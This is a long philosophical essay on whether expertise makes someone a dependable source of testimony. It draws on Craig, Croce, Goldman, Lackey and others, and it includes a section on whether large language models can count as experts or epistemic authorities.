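# Does expertise make someone a dependable source of testimony?

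## What it means to depend on someone's word

In philosophy, testimony is the act of telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, so that they can believe it on the teller's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the term whenever one person tells another something, not just to evidence in court. People learn their own date of birth this way, and most of what they know about history, medicine and politics. Anyone who learns by testimony depends on a source, and the obvious choice is an expert, someone whose knowledge, understanding and skill in a subject go well beyond most people's. But knowing a subject well is different from being someone others can safely rely on, and it is not obvious how far expertise makes a person reliable in this way.

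Suppose a man gets a sudden headache, the worst he has ever had, and rings a neighbour who trained as a doctor. She knows that most headaches are harmless, but that one that reaches full force within a minute or so can mean bleeding around the brain, and that he should then go to an emergency department at once. The call can still go wrong in several ways. He might ask whether he can take ibuprofen on an empty stomach, and she might answer correctly without asking how the pain began. She might ask, suspect a bleed, and play it down because she doesn't want to frighten him. She might tell him he needs imaging to exclude a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which he takes to mean an appointment some time next week. She might decide from the sound of his voice that he has a migraine, without realising that nobody could tell that over the phone. Or she might do everything right, and he might still follow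 his brother-in-law's more forceful advice to sleep it off.

Knowing more neurology would probably not have saved most of these calls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists lies, deception, error, and poor or misleading expression as ways a speaker can fail. That list covers some of the neighbour's failures, but not the ibuprofen answer, which was true, sincere and clear, or the case of the brother-in-law, where the problem was whom the man chose to believe.

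Speakers can fail in many ways, and philosophers still disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe one. David Hume thought that trust in testimony rests on experience, because people have found that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid answered that children trust most when they have the least experience, so the disposition to trust must be innate rather than inferred from evidence. Reductionists, who follow Hume, require a hearer to have independent reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists, who follow Reid, require only that the hearer has no good reason for doubt. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) reconstructs a central argument for Reid's side. People clearly gain knowledge from testimony, they generally cannot check a speaker's trustworthiness, and so they must have a right to presume it. Fricker rejects the second step. She agrees that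 a hearer cannot hope to show that testimony as a whole is reliable, but argues that the hearer need only show that this speaker is trustworthy about this remark, which is often possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her opponents reply that her standard excludes small children, who have no such reasons, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. Non-reductionists have trouble with other cases, such as an anonymous blogger whom a reader has no particular reason either to doubt or to believe. Some hybrid views require reasons from adults but not children, and others require weak reasons from the hearer and actual reliability from the speaker.

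A general right to believe people would not have helped the man with the headache much, because the neighbour and the brother-in-law told him different things and he had to choose between them.

### Craig's good informant

Edward Craig begins with that need to pick. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he asks what people need the concept of knowledge for, instead of testing definitions of it against odd cases. He imagines a simplified community, which Kusch and McKenna's *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology* describes as small, co-operative and mostly face to face, with members of unequal skills and talents. These people need true beliefs to survive. Their own eyes and ears supply too few, so they have to ask each other, and since some make better informants than others, they need a way of telling which. In Craig's example, quoted in Cassidy-Brinn's *Epistemic Authority in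 Context* (2011), a tiger is about, Fred is up a tree and Mabel is in a cave, so Fred is the one to ask.

Geuskens (2018), in *Epistemic Justice*, reproduces Craig's list of what the inquirer, the person who wants to know, needs from Fred. Besides having the right answer, Fred should be accessible here and now, recognisable to the inquirer as someone likely to be right, as likely to be right as the inquirer's concerns require, and able to communicate with the inquirer. Kusch and McKenna break this down further into six elements, including honesty, being understandable, and being able to make the inquirer believe the answer. Craig offers the list as a description of the typical good informant rather than a strict definition. Someone who lacks an item may still be good enough in unusual circumstances.

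How likely an informant must be to be right depends on the asker. Cassidy-Brinn points out that a person who has to decide immediately may accept an informant with slightly better than even chances, while a person for whom a mistake would be devastating will want much better odds. The requirement of recognition matters because the inquirer cannot check the answer directly. If she could, she would not need to ask. So she looks for what Craig calls an indicator property, a feature that she can detect without already knowing the answer and that correlates closely with being right. For questions about tigers, being at the top of a tree is an indicator property. For a doctor, it will be a cluster of features.

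A good informant is still not quite the same as a person who knows. Craig derives the concept of a knower from that of a good informant by a process he calls objectivisation. People start to recommend informants to each other for later use and for purposes they can't foresee, so they stop caring whether the informant is nearby, speaks the asker's language, or shows a sign that the asker can read. They also raise the standard of reliability, because the recommendation has to satisfy even a very demanding inquirer. The resulting concept is of somebody very likely to be right, whether or not he is any use to the person in front of him. Cassidy-Brinn's example is Kashim, who knows the time but speaks only Urdu, and Jessica, who wants to know the time but speaks only English. Craig's own examples are a milkman who studies in secret and a little girl who usually lies but happens to be telling the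 truth now.

Critics have used cases of this kind against Craig. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain 2004) collects several of them. Jonathan Dancy objected that a sick person wants a healer she can recognise, but that being recognisable is no part of being a doctor. Richard Feldman raised the case of a knower who will not talk to anyone, and asked what such a person has to do with good informants. MacBain replies that on Craig's view the channels of communication *should* be open, so the silent knower falls short in some way. This seems a stretch, since Craig's "should" reads more naturally as a statement of what the inquirer wants than as a duty on the knower. If the objections succeed, they damage a theory of what knowledge is, but they do not damage Craig's description of the inquirer's needs. They sharpen that description, because each describes someone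 who knows but whom an inquirer cannot use.

### Informants and mere sources of information

Craig also separates informants from mere sources of information. Tree rings show a tree's age and a thermometer shows the temperature, but neither tells anybody anything. People can be mere sources too. In *Group Testimony?*, Miranda Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, from which she can work out that the afternoon was sunny. She can work this out equally well if she overhears him complaining to a companion that he forgot the sun cream. He has told only the companion, and for her his words are evidence in the same way that his nose is.

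Craig gives two reasons, both quoted by Geuskens, why the difference matters even when the resulting belief is the same. One is convenience. Reading tree rings takes some skill, whereas anyone who shares a language with an informant can ask. The other is that an informant is a co-operating human being who can see the point of a question and so pass on something useful that the inquirer didn't know to ask for. Mere sources, in Craig's words, "are never actively helpful". The neighbour who answered only the question about ibuprofen was acting rather like a thermometer, giving accurate information about what he had asked and nothing more.

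Fricker adds a moral difference, using an example from Annette Baier. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he sleeps in one morning, their day goes wrong and they may be annoyed, but he hasn't let them down. Now suppose one of them asks him the time, and he makes up an answer for the fun of spoiling her morning. She can properly resent this because she trusted him, whereas the others only relied on him.

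Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and produce answers in ordinary language. They fit badly on either side of this distinction. Users can ask them things in plain words and get back more than they asked for, which is what makes informants convenient. It is much less clear whether the exchange involves trust in Fricker's sense.

### Five conditions and a disputed sixth

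With some sorting, Craig's requirements give five working conditions for a dependable source, meaning one that usually gives a true and usable answer to an inquirer who relies on it. We can drop his accessibility requirement, because being out of reach on holiday does not make a surgeon undependable.

Competence is the ability to reach the right answer oneself. Mabel may be honest, clear and eager to help, but she lacks competence because she is in a cave and can't see the tiger.

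Awareness of limits means knowing which questions one cannot answer, and saying so. Craig doesn't list it separately, but it follows from his requirement that an informant be likely to be right about the particular question, not just about most questions. If someone who can correctly answer eighty questions in a hundred answers all hundred with equal assurance, the inquirer gets twenty wrong answers and cannot tell which they are. If she says "I don't know" to those twenty, everything she does tell him is true, although she knows no more than before. The neighbour who diagnosed migraine by ear lacked this awareness.

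Candour is saying what one takes to be true, without slanting it or withholding what matters. It corresponds to honesty and to open channels in Craig's scheme. A mechanic who knows that a cheap repair would do but mentions only the expensive one fails in candour without lying. Candour overlaps somewhat with awareness of limits. If Kant has never noticed that his watch is unreliable, he lacks awareness of a limit. If he has noticed and still reads the time off it without a warning, he is withholding something that matters, and he fails both conditions. Fricker includes this second case among the betrayals.

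An informant also needs fit to the asker, which means finding out what the inquirer needs and answering in a way the inquirer can understand and use. Kashim's Urdu is the simplest case where this fit is missing, and the unexplained haemorrhage is a more ordinary one. Since askers differ, the same person can be a good informant for one and a poor one for another. Andow (2014), in *Who knows?*, describes an informant whose competence stays the same but who is forthcoming and sympathetic with some social groups and gives others thinner answers, in the worst cases pitched as if to a child.

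Recognisability is the presence of signs by which an inquirer can tell that a source is dependable. Unlike the other conditions, it concerns the inquirer's position as much as the source's qualities. The studious milkman would give excellent answers, but no one thinks to ask him. Inquirers may also mistake the brother-in-law's loud voice for a sign that he is right, or overlook people who have the facts but lack the signs their society relies on. Catherine Elgin, in *The Mark of a Good Informant* (2020), argues that an account like Craig's therefore promotes testimonial injustice, the failure to give speakers the credit they deserve. Experiments can show which signs laypeople actually use.

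There may be a sixth condition, answerability: being open to blame, correction or sanction for what one has said. An anonymous stranger online who recommends a dose of some drug and cannot be found afterwards lacks it. Kusch and McKenna report Michael Williams's view that mature human knowledge depends on an institution for marking accountability, due diligence and liability to sanction, and the resentment of the neighbour whom Kant deceives also suggests that answerability matters. But the neighbours who set their clocks by Kant's habits got the right time on most days, and had nobody to blame when they didn't. Philosophers disagree about why answerability matters. It may matter only because it gives people a motive to be careful and candid, in which case it helps to produce other conditions and does not belong beside them. Or it may be what taking someone's word consists in, as opposed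 to reading an instrument.

Whether expertise makes a source dependable involves two questions. Experts are competent over a whole subject more or less by definition, though definitions vary and some include helping others. The first question is therefore whether awareness of limits, candour, fit and recognisability tend to accompany that competence, or whether knowing a great deal can interfere with them. The second is whether someone can be dependable without expertise. On single questions, it seems they can. Fred has no special learning about tigers, only a good view. The man with the headache would have been well served by ringing someone whose only medical knowledge was that a headache like his is an emergency, and who told him so in words he could act on.

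## Definitions of an expert, and whether they include helping others

Some philosophers define an expert as someone who can help other people. On this definition, a person who can't help anyone isn't an expert, which partly settles whether experts are dependable sources before anyone looks at the evidence. If the definition is wrong, someone can be a good expert but a very poor source of testimony. The choice of definition therefore matters, though perhaps less than one would expect from the amount of argument about it.

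### Helping, and having more true beliefs

The best-known definition that includes helping comes from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. In its 2018 version, a person is an expert in a domain if and only if she can help others, especially laypeople, solve a range of problems or carry out a range of tasks in it that they could not manage by themselves, by passing on her special knowledge or skill. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019) quotes this version and criticizes it. David Coady takes a view similar to Goldman's in *What to Believe Now* (2012), where the expert's practical role is to be "someone laypeople can go to in order to receive accurate answers".

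This leaves open what in the expert's head makes the help possible. Goldman answers that an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the domain than most people do. He adds that the expert must have a substantial number of true beliefs, since someone could know more about a subject than most people and still know very little about it. He admits he can't say clearly how many that is.

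Croce, following Coady and Oliver Scholz, objects to the clause about false beliefs because the surest way to avoid false beliefs on a subject is to have no beliefs about it. His example is a herbalist who suspends judgement on all matters concerning conventional medical trials. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment, while the oncologists testing it may well have some, but a patient who wants to know about side effects should ask the oncologists. Croce therefore drops the clause and keeps only "more true beliefs".

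This leaves out too much for a person who has to rely on the answers. Suppose an oncologist has 900 true beliefs about a treatment and 300 false ones, and a well-read patient has 90 true and 10 false. The oncologist knows ten times as much, but if each of them states a belief picked at random, the oncologist is wrong a quarter of the time and the patient a tenth. Croce mentions in passing that Goldman has considered requiring a high ratio of true to false beliefs, which would solve this problem. But an oncologist could meet that requirement and still be unaware of her limits, because she might not know which of her beliefs were shaky.

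Coady rejects the threshold, and Croce agrees that a definition built on helping doesn't need one. Croce imagines Emma, who has read an introductory medical textbook and belongs to a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick by spiritual powers. By any outside standard she is a beginner. But she could teach her neighbours a lot of true medicine, so she would be an expert if the capacity to help were enough to make someone an expert.

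### The memoriser, the grandmother and the chemist

Croce's main argument uses a series of invented people. Denny is a young ski instructor with an exceptional memory, whose lazy brother Brett has to pass a licensing exam in physiology. The examiners have given every candidate a list of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, from which a computer will pick 100 at random. Denny memorises all 10,000 questions and their correct answers. During the exam, Brett sends him screenshots and Denny sends back the answers, getting five wrong on purpose to avoid suspicion. Brett scores 95% and passes with distinction.

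Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, enough to meet any sensible threshold, and he has certainly helped others. Yet hardly anyone would call him an expert in physiology. Croce thinks this is because Denny lacks understanding, since he can't see how any of the answers bears on any other. A lack of justification wouldn't explain it, in Croce's view, because Denny took his beliefs from the examiners' own list, which is a reliable source, and many epistemologists would say that he knows them by testimony. Croce therefore replaces Goldman's truth condition with a better understanding of the domain than most people have. He borrows three dimensions of understanding from Catherine Elgin: breadth (fitting a belief into a larger body of beliefs), depth (how many beliefs there are, and how many inferences connect them) and significance (seeing why a belief matters as well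 as that it is true).

People could rely on Denny completely if their question is on the list. If it is slightly different, they get no answer or, if Denny is careless, the answer to whichever listed question sounds most like theirs. This is largely why a source's understanding matters to inquirers, who seldom phrase their questions the way the source learned the answers.

Croce then argues that someone who really understands a subject may still lack the ability to help others. Helping requires what he calls novice-oriented abilities, the intellectual virtues needed to respond properly to a layperson who depends on an expert. He lists sensitivity to the novice's needs, intellectual generosity, intellectual empathy, sensitivity to what the novice already has to work with, and maieutic ability, which means asking questions that lead people to understand a thing for themselves. Someone without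 these abilities may find her own theory so clear that she can't tell what a listener is missing. She may make an explanation too hard or, if she underrates the listener, too simple. Or she may see exactly what the listener needs but not think of the question that would help him understand.

Fit to the asker requires most of this, although generosity has more to do with being willing. Croce offers no data here, and he concedes that working out which dispositions help novices is probably partly an empirical task. His argument requires only that someone could understand a subject and be unable to help others with it, and the great scholar who lectures badly is a familiar example. The argument doesn't establish how common such people are.

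Croce next argues that Goldman's definition is too weak. Loren, a grandmother, has a vague idea of how fish breathe, which is enough to explain it to a grandson who has no idea. Croce's friend Yaos has taken an introductory course in Portuguese and can teach him what she has just learned. Neither woman knows more than most people about her subject, but Croce thinks both satisfy the definition because they can help somebody with something he couldn't have managed alone. He calls such people epistemic authorities, meaning that they are more reliable than a particular inquirer on some subject and use novice-oriented abilities to answer that inquirer's questions. Loren is an authority for her grandson but would not be one for a marine biologist.

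Goldman could resist this. His definition refers to a variety of problems that "others" cannot solve, and if "others" means most adults, Loren doesn't qualify as an expert. Croce takes the definition to require only the ability to help somebody, but it can be read in other ways.

The case of Shyler, a chemist who has made and published discoveries but has no novice-oriented abilities, is harder to answer. She works alone as far as she can and deals with people only as much as she must to keep her job. Croce considers her plainly an expert in chemistry, and if she is, an expert need not be able to help laypeople. One could reply that her discoveries will eventually help laypeople, once others have explained them, but this makes "helping" so broad that, as Croce says, it is no longer clear what specific capacity Shyler and Loren are supposed to share.

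Croce concludes that experts are people who can advance their field by giving true answers to its disputed questions. This takes better understanding than most people have, together with research-oriented abilities such as thoroughness, perseverance, creativity and open-mindedness. Authorities are people who can help inquirers. One person can be both, and Croce thinks inquirers do best with a teacher who is, because they then learn fresh material from someone who works on it first-hand. But being one doesn't make someone the other. He concludes that experts who can't teach would serve society better by getting on with their research.

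This definition has its own problems. Croce borrows Coady's case of an outstanding scholar who, after a car accident, keeps her memory but can no longer do research or take in new information. Croce's definition implies that she is no longer an expert, yet she is as good a source as ever for a student who wants to understand the field as it stood before the accident. The definition also seems to exclude a family doctor with no gift for research, which few people would accept. Croce sets practical skill aside and defines only intellectual expertise, but diagnosing an illness is surely intellectual in large part.

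### Putting honesty and service into the definition

Diederik Stapel, an eminent social psychologist, was exposed in 2011 for fabricating data, and journals eventually retracted 59 of his papers. *We should redefine scientific expertise* (Uygun Tunç, 2022) describes how Stapel designed whole experiments, with the theoretical background, hypotheses, predictions and measurements properly worked out, and then made up the results instead of running them. Goldman's (2001) definition of an expert requires extensive knowledge and the skill to apply it to new questions, and by that standard Stapel was an outstanding expert. Yet Uygun Tunç argues that his answers misled people more than those of an ignoramus who invented numbers at random would have. Nobody examined his results closely because they matched what the dominant theories predicted.

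Extra competence can make a source worse when the source isn't candid. Stapel's knowledge made him more dangerous to rely on, since a less skilful fraud would probably have been caught sooner and misled fewer people. Shyler's knowledge, by contrast, merely fails to reach laypeople.

Uygun Tunç defines a scientific expert as a reliable informant in a scientific domain, someone who asserts competently, honestly and completely when others consult her. An expert's job is to make the truth public, whereas a mere knower aims only to have it for herself. Because many people depend on each expert, experts must also meet a higher standard for asserting something than for privately believing it. The honesty requirement excludes Stapel, while completeness rules out, for example, omitting a known objection to one's evidence or withholding negative findings because they would bring no credit. For Uygun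 Tunç, competence includes the ability to judge how reliable one's own methods are, which distinguishes an expert from an enthusiast. An enthusiast may know the theories in psychology and even which research methods are best, but not why a given method suits a given question.

This definition therefore covers competence, candour and, in large part, awareness of limits. It barely covers fit to the asker, since a statement can be competent, honest and complete but still too difficult for a layperson to understand. Uygun Tunç remarks that much scientific communication takes place among experts anyway. The definition also doesn't make experts easier to recognise. Stapel had the awards, distinctions and research funding that colleagues and the public take as signs of excellence.

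Croce's isolated chemist doesn't refute this view, because Croce relies on how people actually use the word "expert" and Uygun Tunç proposes that they use it differently. She accepts that people would usually still call someone like Stapel an expert, though a bad one. She objects that they then treat his fraud as a moral lapse with no bearing on his standing as an expert. Her objection has some merit, but the new usage would not help anyone decide whom to ask, because everyone would still have called Stapel an expert until somebody exposed him.

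She also denies that an expert must be a single person. An astronomer often couldn't calibrate the space telescope she relies on, so what she asserts rests partly on other people's competence. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposed theories agree on a test and publish the result together, whatever it is. Koch and colleagues ran one in 2020 on how people stereotype social groups. One camp's model left out how conservative or progressive a group seems, and the other camp denied that people spontaneously judge groups by their warmth. Together they found that people spontaneously use both dimensions, along with a third to do with status and ability. Both camps were already experts, and working together made them a better informant than either had been alone.

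The philosopher Christian Quast puts still more into the definition. Croce (2019), in *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, replies to Quast and reproduces his "balanced account". On this account, someone is an objective expert for a given client in a given domain only if, at the time of assessment, she is disposed to serve that client adequately in a particular way and nothing defeats that disposition. The disposition involves primary competence at the service itself, secondary competence at explaining it to the client, and a character that makes her willing to use both.

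Quast calls the account balanced because he thinks that performing the service and having the right dispositions each give wrong results if taken alone. The manager of a translation company provides translations by sending every job to freelancers, but isn't an expert translator because the manager can't translate. A wine consultant may value a cellar correctly, but Quast no longer counts her as an expert if she can't or won't explain a figure that surprises her client. But he does count his father-in-law, a hobby craftsman who could deal with a leaking drain pipe for Quast and his wife, as an expert for the two of them.

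Croce thinks that this definition makes expertise too easy to attain in some cases and too hard in others. Because expertise now depends on the client, its domains can be as narrow as the client's needs. The father-in-law becomes an expert in something like mending drain pipes at the Quasts' place, and Croce's aunt Renata, who helps the inhabitants of a Ligurian village to like and comment on Facebook posts, becomes an expert in that. But the requirement to explain excludes a civil engineer who knows how to demolish a bridge but can't explain the technique to the public. It also excludes a physicist, whom Croce names Ivory Tower, who refuses to discuss his work with laypeople but serves them very well by developing cameras that could help rescue teams find people through walls.

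Whether Quast's requirement is plausible seems to depend largely on whether the expert does something for people or tells them something. A driver who crosses a bridge relies on an engineer who has told him nothing, and once the father-in-law has stopped the leak, nobody needs him to explain the pipe. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* makes the general point that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. But the wine consultant's client receives only a statement, and if he can't taste the difference himself, her reasons are among the few things he can use to judge it. So the requirement seems wrong for plumbers but more plausible for sources of testimony.

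Some accounts also bring in public recognition. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that someone has an expert's authority only if the non-expert public judges them to be an expert. Watson (2025) describes and rejects this view in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, arguing that the public is not equipped to adjudicate when experts disagree. Croce similarly worries that, on Quast's account, the more someone's status as an expert depends on particular clients, the greater the risk that those clients will trust people who aren't experts.

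### How much of the dispute is about a word

Two philosophers could agree on everything Shyler knows, everything she has discovered and how badly a conversation with her goes, and still disagree about whether to call her an expert. No evidence would settle that disagreement. A fair amount of the dispute is of this kind, as Croce's reply to Quast illustrates. By the end of the reply, he recognises two broad kinds of expertise. Domain-oriented experts include innovators and practitioners, such as plumbers and doctors, so family doctors count as experts again. Novice-oriented experts can explain a domain to laypeople, and are typically teachers and popularisers of science. Croce had argued that helping novices doesn't make anyone an expert. He now treats it as an expertise of its own, without having changed his mind about what any particular person knows or can do.

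On all of these accounts, the ability to help is something beyond knowledge, though the wording differs. Croce gives it a separate name. Quast lists it as a further component, which someone with primary competence may lack. Uygun Tunç says that honesty, sincerity and transparency are largely independent of knowledge and skill. Goldman defines an expert by her ability to help, and true beliefs are meant to explain how she does it, but Shyler has plenty of true beliefs and can't help a layperson.

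If the definition of an expert includes helping others, unhelpful chemists no longer count as experts, but they don't become any more helpful, and an inquirer looking at a list of chemists still can't tell which ones they are. A definition that leaves out helping is better for finding out whether expertise makes a source dependable, because it leaves that question open. A degree also mostly certifies expertise in this sense, though people who hear the word "expert" may well expect more.

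### AI systems as experts or authorities

Philosophers have also applied these definitions to AI systems, and their conclusions tend to depend on whether they consider what a system does or what goes on inside it. Some scholars have argued that when a machine-learning system predicts very accurately, people should grant it expertise and authority and are obliged to rely on it. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) rejects this view with an argument that recalls Denny's, on the grounds that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they don't manifest. However, it argues that a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, the University of Zurich's notice announcing the paper, adds that AI systems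 by themselves, including large language models, can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

The argument that AI systems are not experts rests mostly on how they work internally. An AI system that correctly answers questions a discipline had not settled does what Croce says experts are for, so the objection has to be that it does so without understanding. Denny's lack of understanding showed because he could not handle new questions. If a system can answer new questions, an inquirer has less reason to mind how it does so, although he might still worry that its success on one unfamiliar question is weaker evidence about the next than a person's success would be.

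Chatbots are almost the reverse of Shyler on the other side of Croce's distinction, the ability to help others. They will rephrase an explanation for a child or an engineer as many times as the user asks. It is doubtful that this amounts to intellectual generosity or empathy, since Croce means these as virtues, but it helps the user in some of the same ways.

Rico Hauswald has defended the idea that LLMs can be epistemic authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lays out Hauswald's reasoning before attacking it. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a domain than novices do. Knowing and understanding require beliefs, and LLMs have none, so they cannot be authorities. Yet Hauswald finds that users relate to LLMs in several of the ways that novices relate to human authorities. One could deny that LLMs are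 authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard view, and Hauswald does the last. On his account, a user defers to an LLM by treating its outputs as signs that certain propositions are true, strong enough to justify adopting the attitude the output suggests. The outputs are suitable for this to the extent that they are reliably related to the truth.

This makes LLMs similar to Craig's mere sources of information, such as thermometers. If LLMs are authorities and thermometers are not, the reason must be that using an LLM resembles dealing with a human authority.

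Mizrahi instead denies that LLM outputs are good signs. He calls LLMs bullshit machines, using "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense of talk produced without regard for truth, and concludes that they deserve no epistemic respect. He also objects that they can't take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable, which again appeals to the disputed condition of answerability. In early 2026 Hauswald replied with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, which had also published Mizrahi's piece. That is a fair question, since Denny's answers are right even though he cares about getting his brother through an exam and perhaps not at all about physiology. A system's indifference to truth doesn't settle whether its outputs are usually true, so we have to test them.

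Another exchange from 2026 concerns the popular analogy between AI and human experts, which Boisseau attacked. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They see AI as a novel case, in which being a scientific instrument doesn't rule out being an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that AI shares features with both and that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. If Majszak and Sartori are right about the analogy, its defenders can give up the word "expert" without losing much. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) does something like this by describing AI "pseudoexperts", which people have to choose among much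 as they choose among human experts.

People who write requirements for AI systems don't have to use the word "expert". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that philosophers have traditionally based trustworthiness on expertise while also giving it a moral dimension. For an AI agent, it requires demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Stapel would have appeared to meet the first requirement until someone asked to see his data.

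## Philosophical arguments about sincerity, trust and answerability

A common view of testimony, which philosophers call the transmission view, is that speakers pass their knowledge on to hearers. If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells a friend, the friend then knows it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the view into two claims: a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge, and a hearer who believes a knowledgeable speaker, with no good reason for doubt, thereby comes to know. Supporters compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember today what they never knew. If both claims were true, an inquirer would need little more than a speaker who knows the answer and will share it. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that both are false.

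### Speakers who don't believe what they say

Lackey's best-known case is Stella, a devout creationist who teaches fourth-graders. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution and follows the rules of her job, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, and since knowing something normally involves believing it, she doesn't know it either. The children believe her, and Lackey thinks they now know something their teacher doesn't, because their knowledge depends on the reliability of Stella's statements rather than on her beliefs.

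Paul Faulkner (2009), in a review of *Learning from Words*, replies that Stella is passing on what other people know. The children get their belief from her, but it counts as knowledge because her lesson connects them to someone earlier in the chain who knows. This saves the transmission view by loosening it slightly, so that someone in the chain must know, but not necessarily the last speaker. Peter Graham describes a variant that makes even the looser view hard to accept. His creationist teacher finds a fossil on a field trip, works out what an evolutionary biologist would conclude from it, and tells the pupils that conclusion. Nobody earlier in the chain knew anything about this fossil.

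According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi replies that Stella's pupils don't gain knowledge from her lessons. They rely on a person who would mislead them if her job depended on it, and he doubts that knowledge can come from such a source. He is right that her reliability is narrow. If the school board adopted a creationist syllabus, Stella would teach it with relief. If a child asks how an eye could have evolved, and the lesson plan doesn't cover eyes, she has to choose between making up a biologist's answer and giving her own. Within the lesson plan, though, the children hear exactly what a convinced Darwinian would have told them. Stella isn't candid, since she doesn't say what she believes, but the school board's rules keep her lessons reliable, as candour would if she believed what she taught.

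In the other case, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her consistently mistake each kind of animal for another, so that when she sees a zebra she believes it is an elephant. After a surgeon alters the lesion, she also begins to lie about animals just as consistently, saying "zebra" whenever she believes she has seen an elephant. The two faults cancel out, so everything she tells people about the animals is true. Although she has false beliefs and intends to deceive, Lackey thinks her hearers can learn from her which animals are nearby. Lackey concludes that hearers need a speaker whose statements are reliable, whether or not her beliefs are.

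Faulkner agrees that someone could learn about animals from Bertha, but only as they would from a thermometer, by noticing that her reports are accurate and inferring that there is a zebra. In ordinary testimony people tell others what they believe, and Bertha can't do that when she reports a zebra, because she believes there is an elephant. So for Faulkner she is no counterexample to a theory about ordinary testimony. Lackey can answer that this assumes the theory it is meant to defend. But Bertha does seem a poor source for a practical reason. Her accuracy depends on two defects cancelling each other out, and if a doctor cured either of them, she would be wrong about every animal on the list. The pattern also doesn't cover follow-up questions, such as how she could tell that the animal was a zebra, because she thinks she saw an elephant.

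Both cases show that speakers can make true statements they don't believe, but not that this happens often. Most speakers' statements on most subjects reflect their competence because they say what they believe, so an inquirer who suspects insincerity has lost his main reason to expect the truth. Stella is an exception because an institution controls what she says, and Bertha because Lackey designed her to be one.

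### What the hearer has to contribute

Lackey also argues that a speaker's knowledge is not enough to give the hearer knowledge. In one of her cases, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn. It is doubtful that Quinn then knows it too, because he would have believed Kevin just as firmly despite overwhelming evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey therefore takes the hybrid view that the hearer needs reasons and the speaker must be reliable. The hearer's reasons are not enough by themselves either. In another case, a man is told by a friend he rightly trusts that Pauline is an authority on birds, so he believes what she tells him about the albatross. The friend is mistaken, and Pauline knows nothing about birds, so the man lacks knowledge even though he behaved sensibly.

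Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, describe the argument over Lackey's cases as being in limbo and try to settle it by calculation. They treat a speaker's statement as evidence, and the hearer uses it to update his confidence in a claim by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. His new confidence is 1/(1 + bx). Here b is his prior probability that the claim is false, divided by his prior probability that it is true. x is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were false, divided by the probability that she would make it if the claim were true. They assume only that knowing something requires confidence above some threshold.

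Suppose the threshold for knowledge is 90% confidence, and a doctor knows a patient's rash is harmless. The patient has been reading about skin cancer and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the rash is harmless, so b is 19. He thinks the doctor is ten times more likely to say "harmless" if the rash is harmless than if it isn't, so x is 0.1. After hearing her, he is about 34% confident, which is a large increase but still far below the threshold. Now suppose the doctor is only 85% sure, while the patient, who had the same rash last year, starts at 80%. Here b is 0.25, and if x is again 0.1, he ends up almost 98% confident. If nothing else prevents it, he can now know the rash is harmless even though the doctor doesn't.

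The first calculation describes a common problem for experts. A correct and honest answer may not change the mind of somebody who started far from it. The second seems less damaging to the transmission view, because last year's rash supplies much of the patient's evidence, and a defender can say that the patient's knowledge comes only partly from the doctor's word.

A hearer also needs some protection against false testimony from other people she might have asked. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker starts from the idea that a belief isn't knowledge if it is true only by luck, meaning that the believer could easily have gone wrong using the same method. False testimony is common enough that most people could easily come across some. So by this standard a hearer gains knowledge from testimony only if she has a filter that would have blocked every false statement she could easily have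 met. The filter can be a conscious judgement about the speaker or a process she never notices.

Whether an expert's word gives someone knowledge therefore depends partly on who else is around. The man with the headache might have rung his brother-in-law first. If he would have believed whichever of them he reached, then getting correct advice from the neighbour would have been luck. If nobody around him had been overconfident, he would have needed hardly any filter on whom he believed.

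In laboratory tests, people are bad at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying, which suggests that few people have an effective filter. Fricker answers that outside the laboratory people use what they know about the speaker and the situation, rather than his behaviour. She adds that if the filters do turn out to be poor, perhaps speakers and hearers both need to do better. Her own doubts about the standard come from cases in which people seem to gain knowledge without meeting it, so she proposes a variant that she calls approved-list reliabilism. It resembles Alvin Goldman's suggestion that people judge whether a belief is justified by checking how the believer formed it against a mental list of approved methods.

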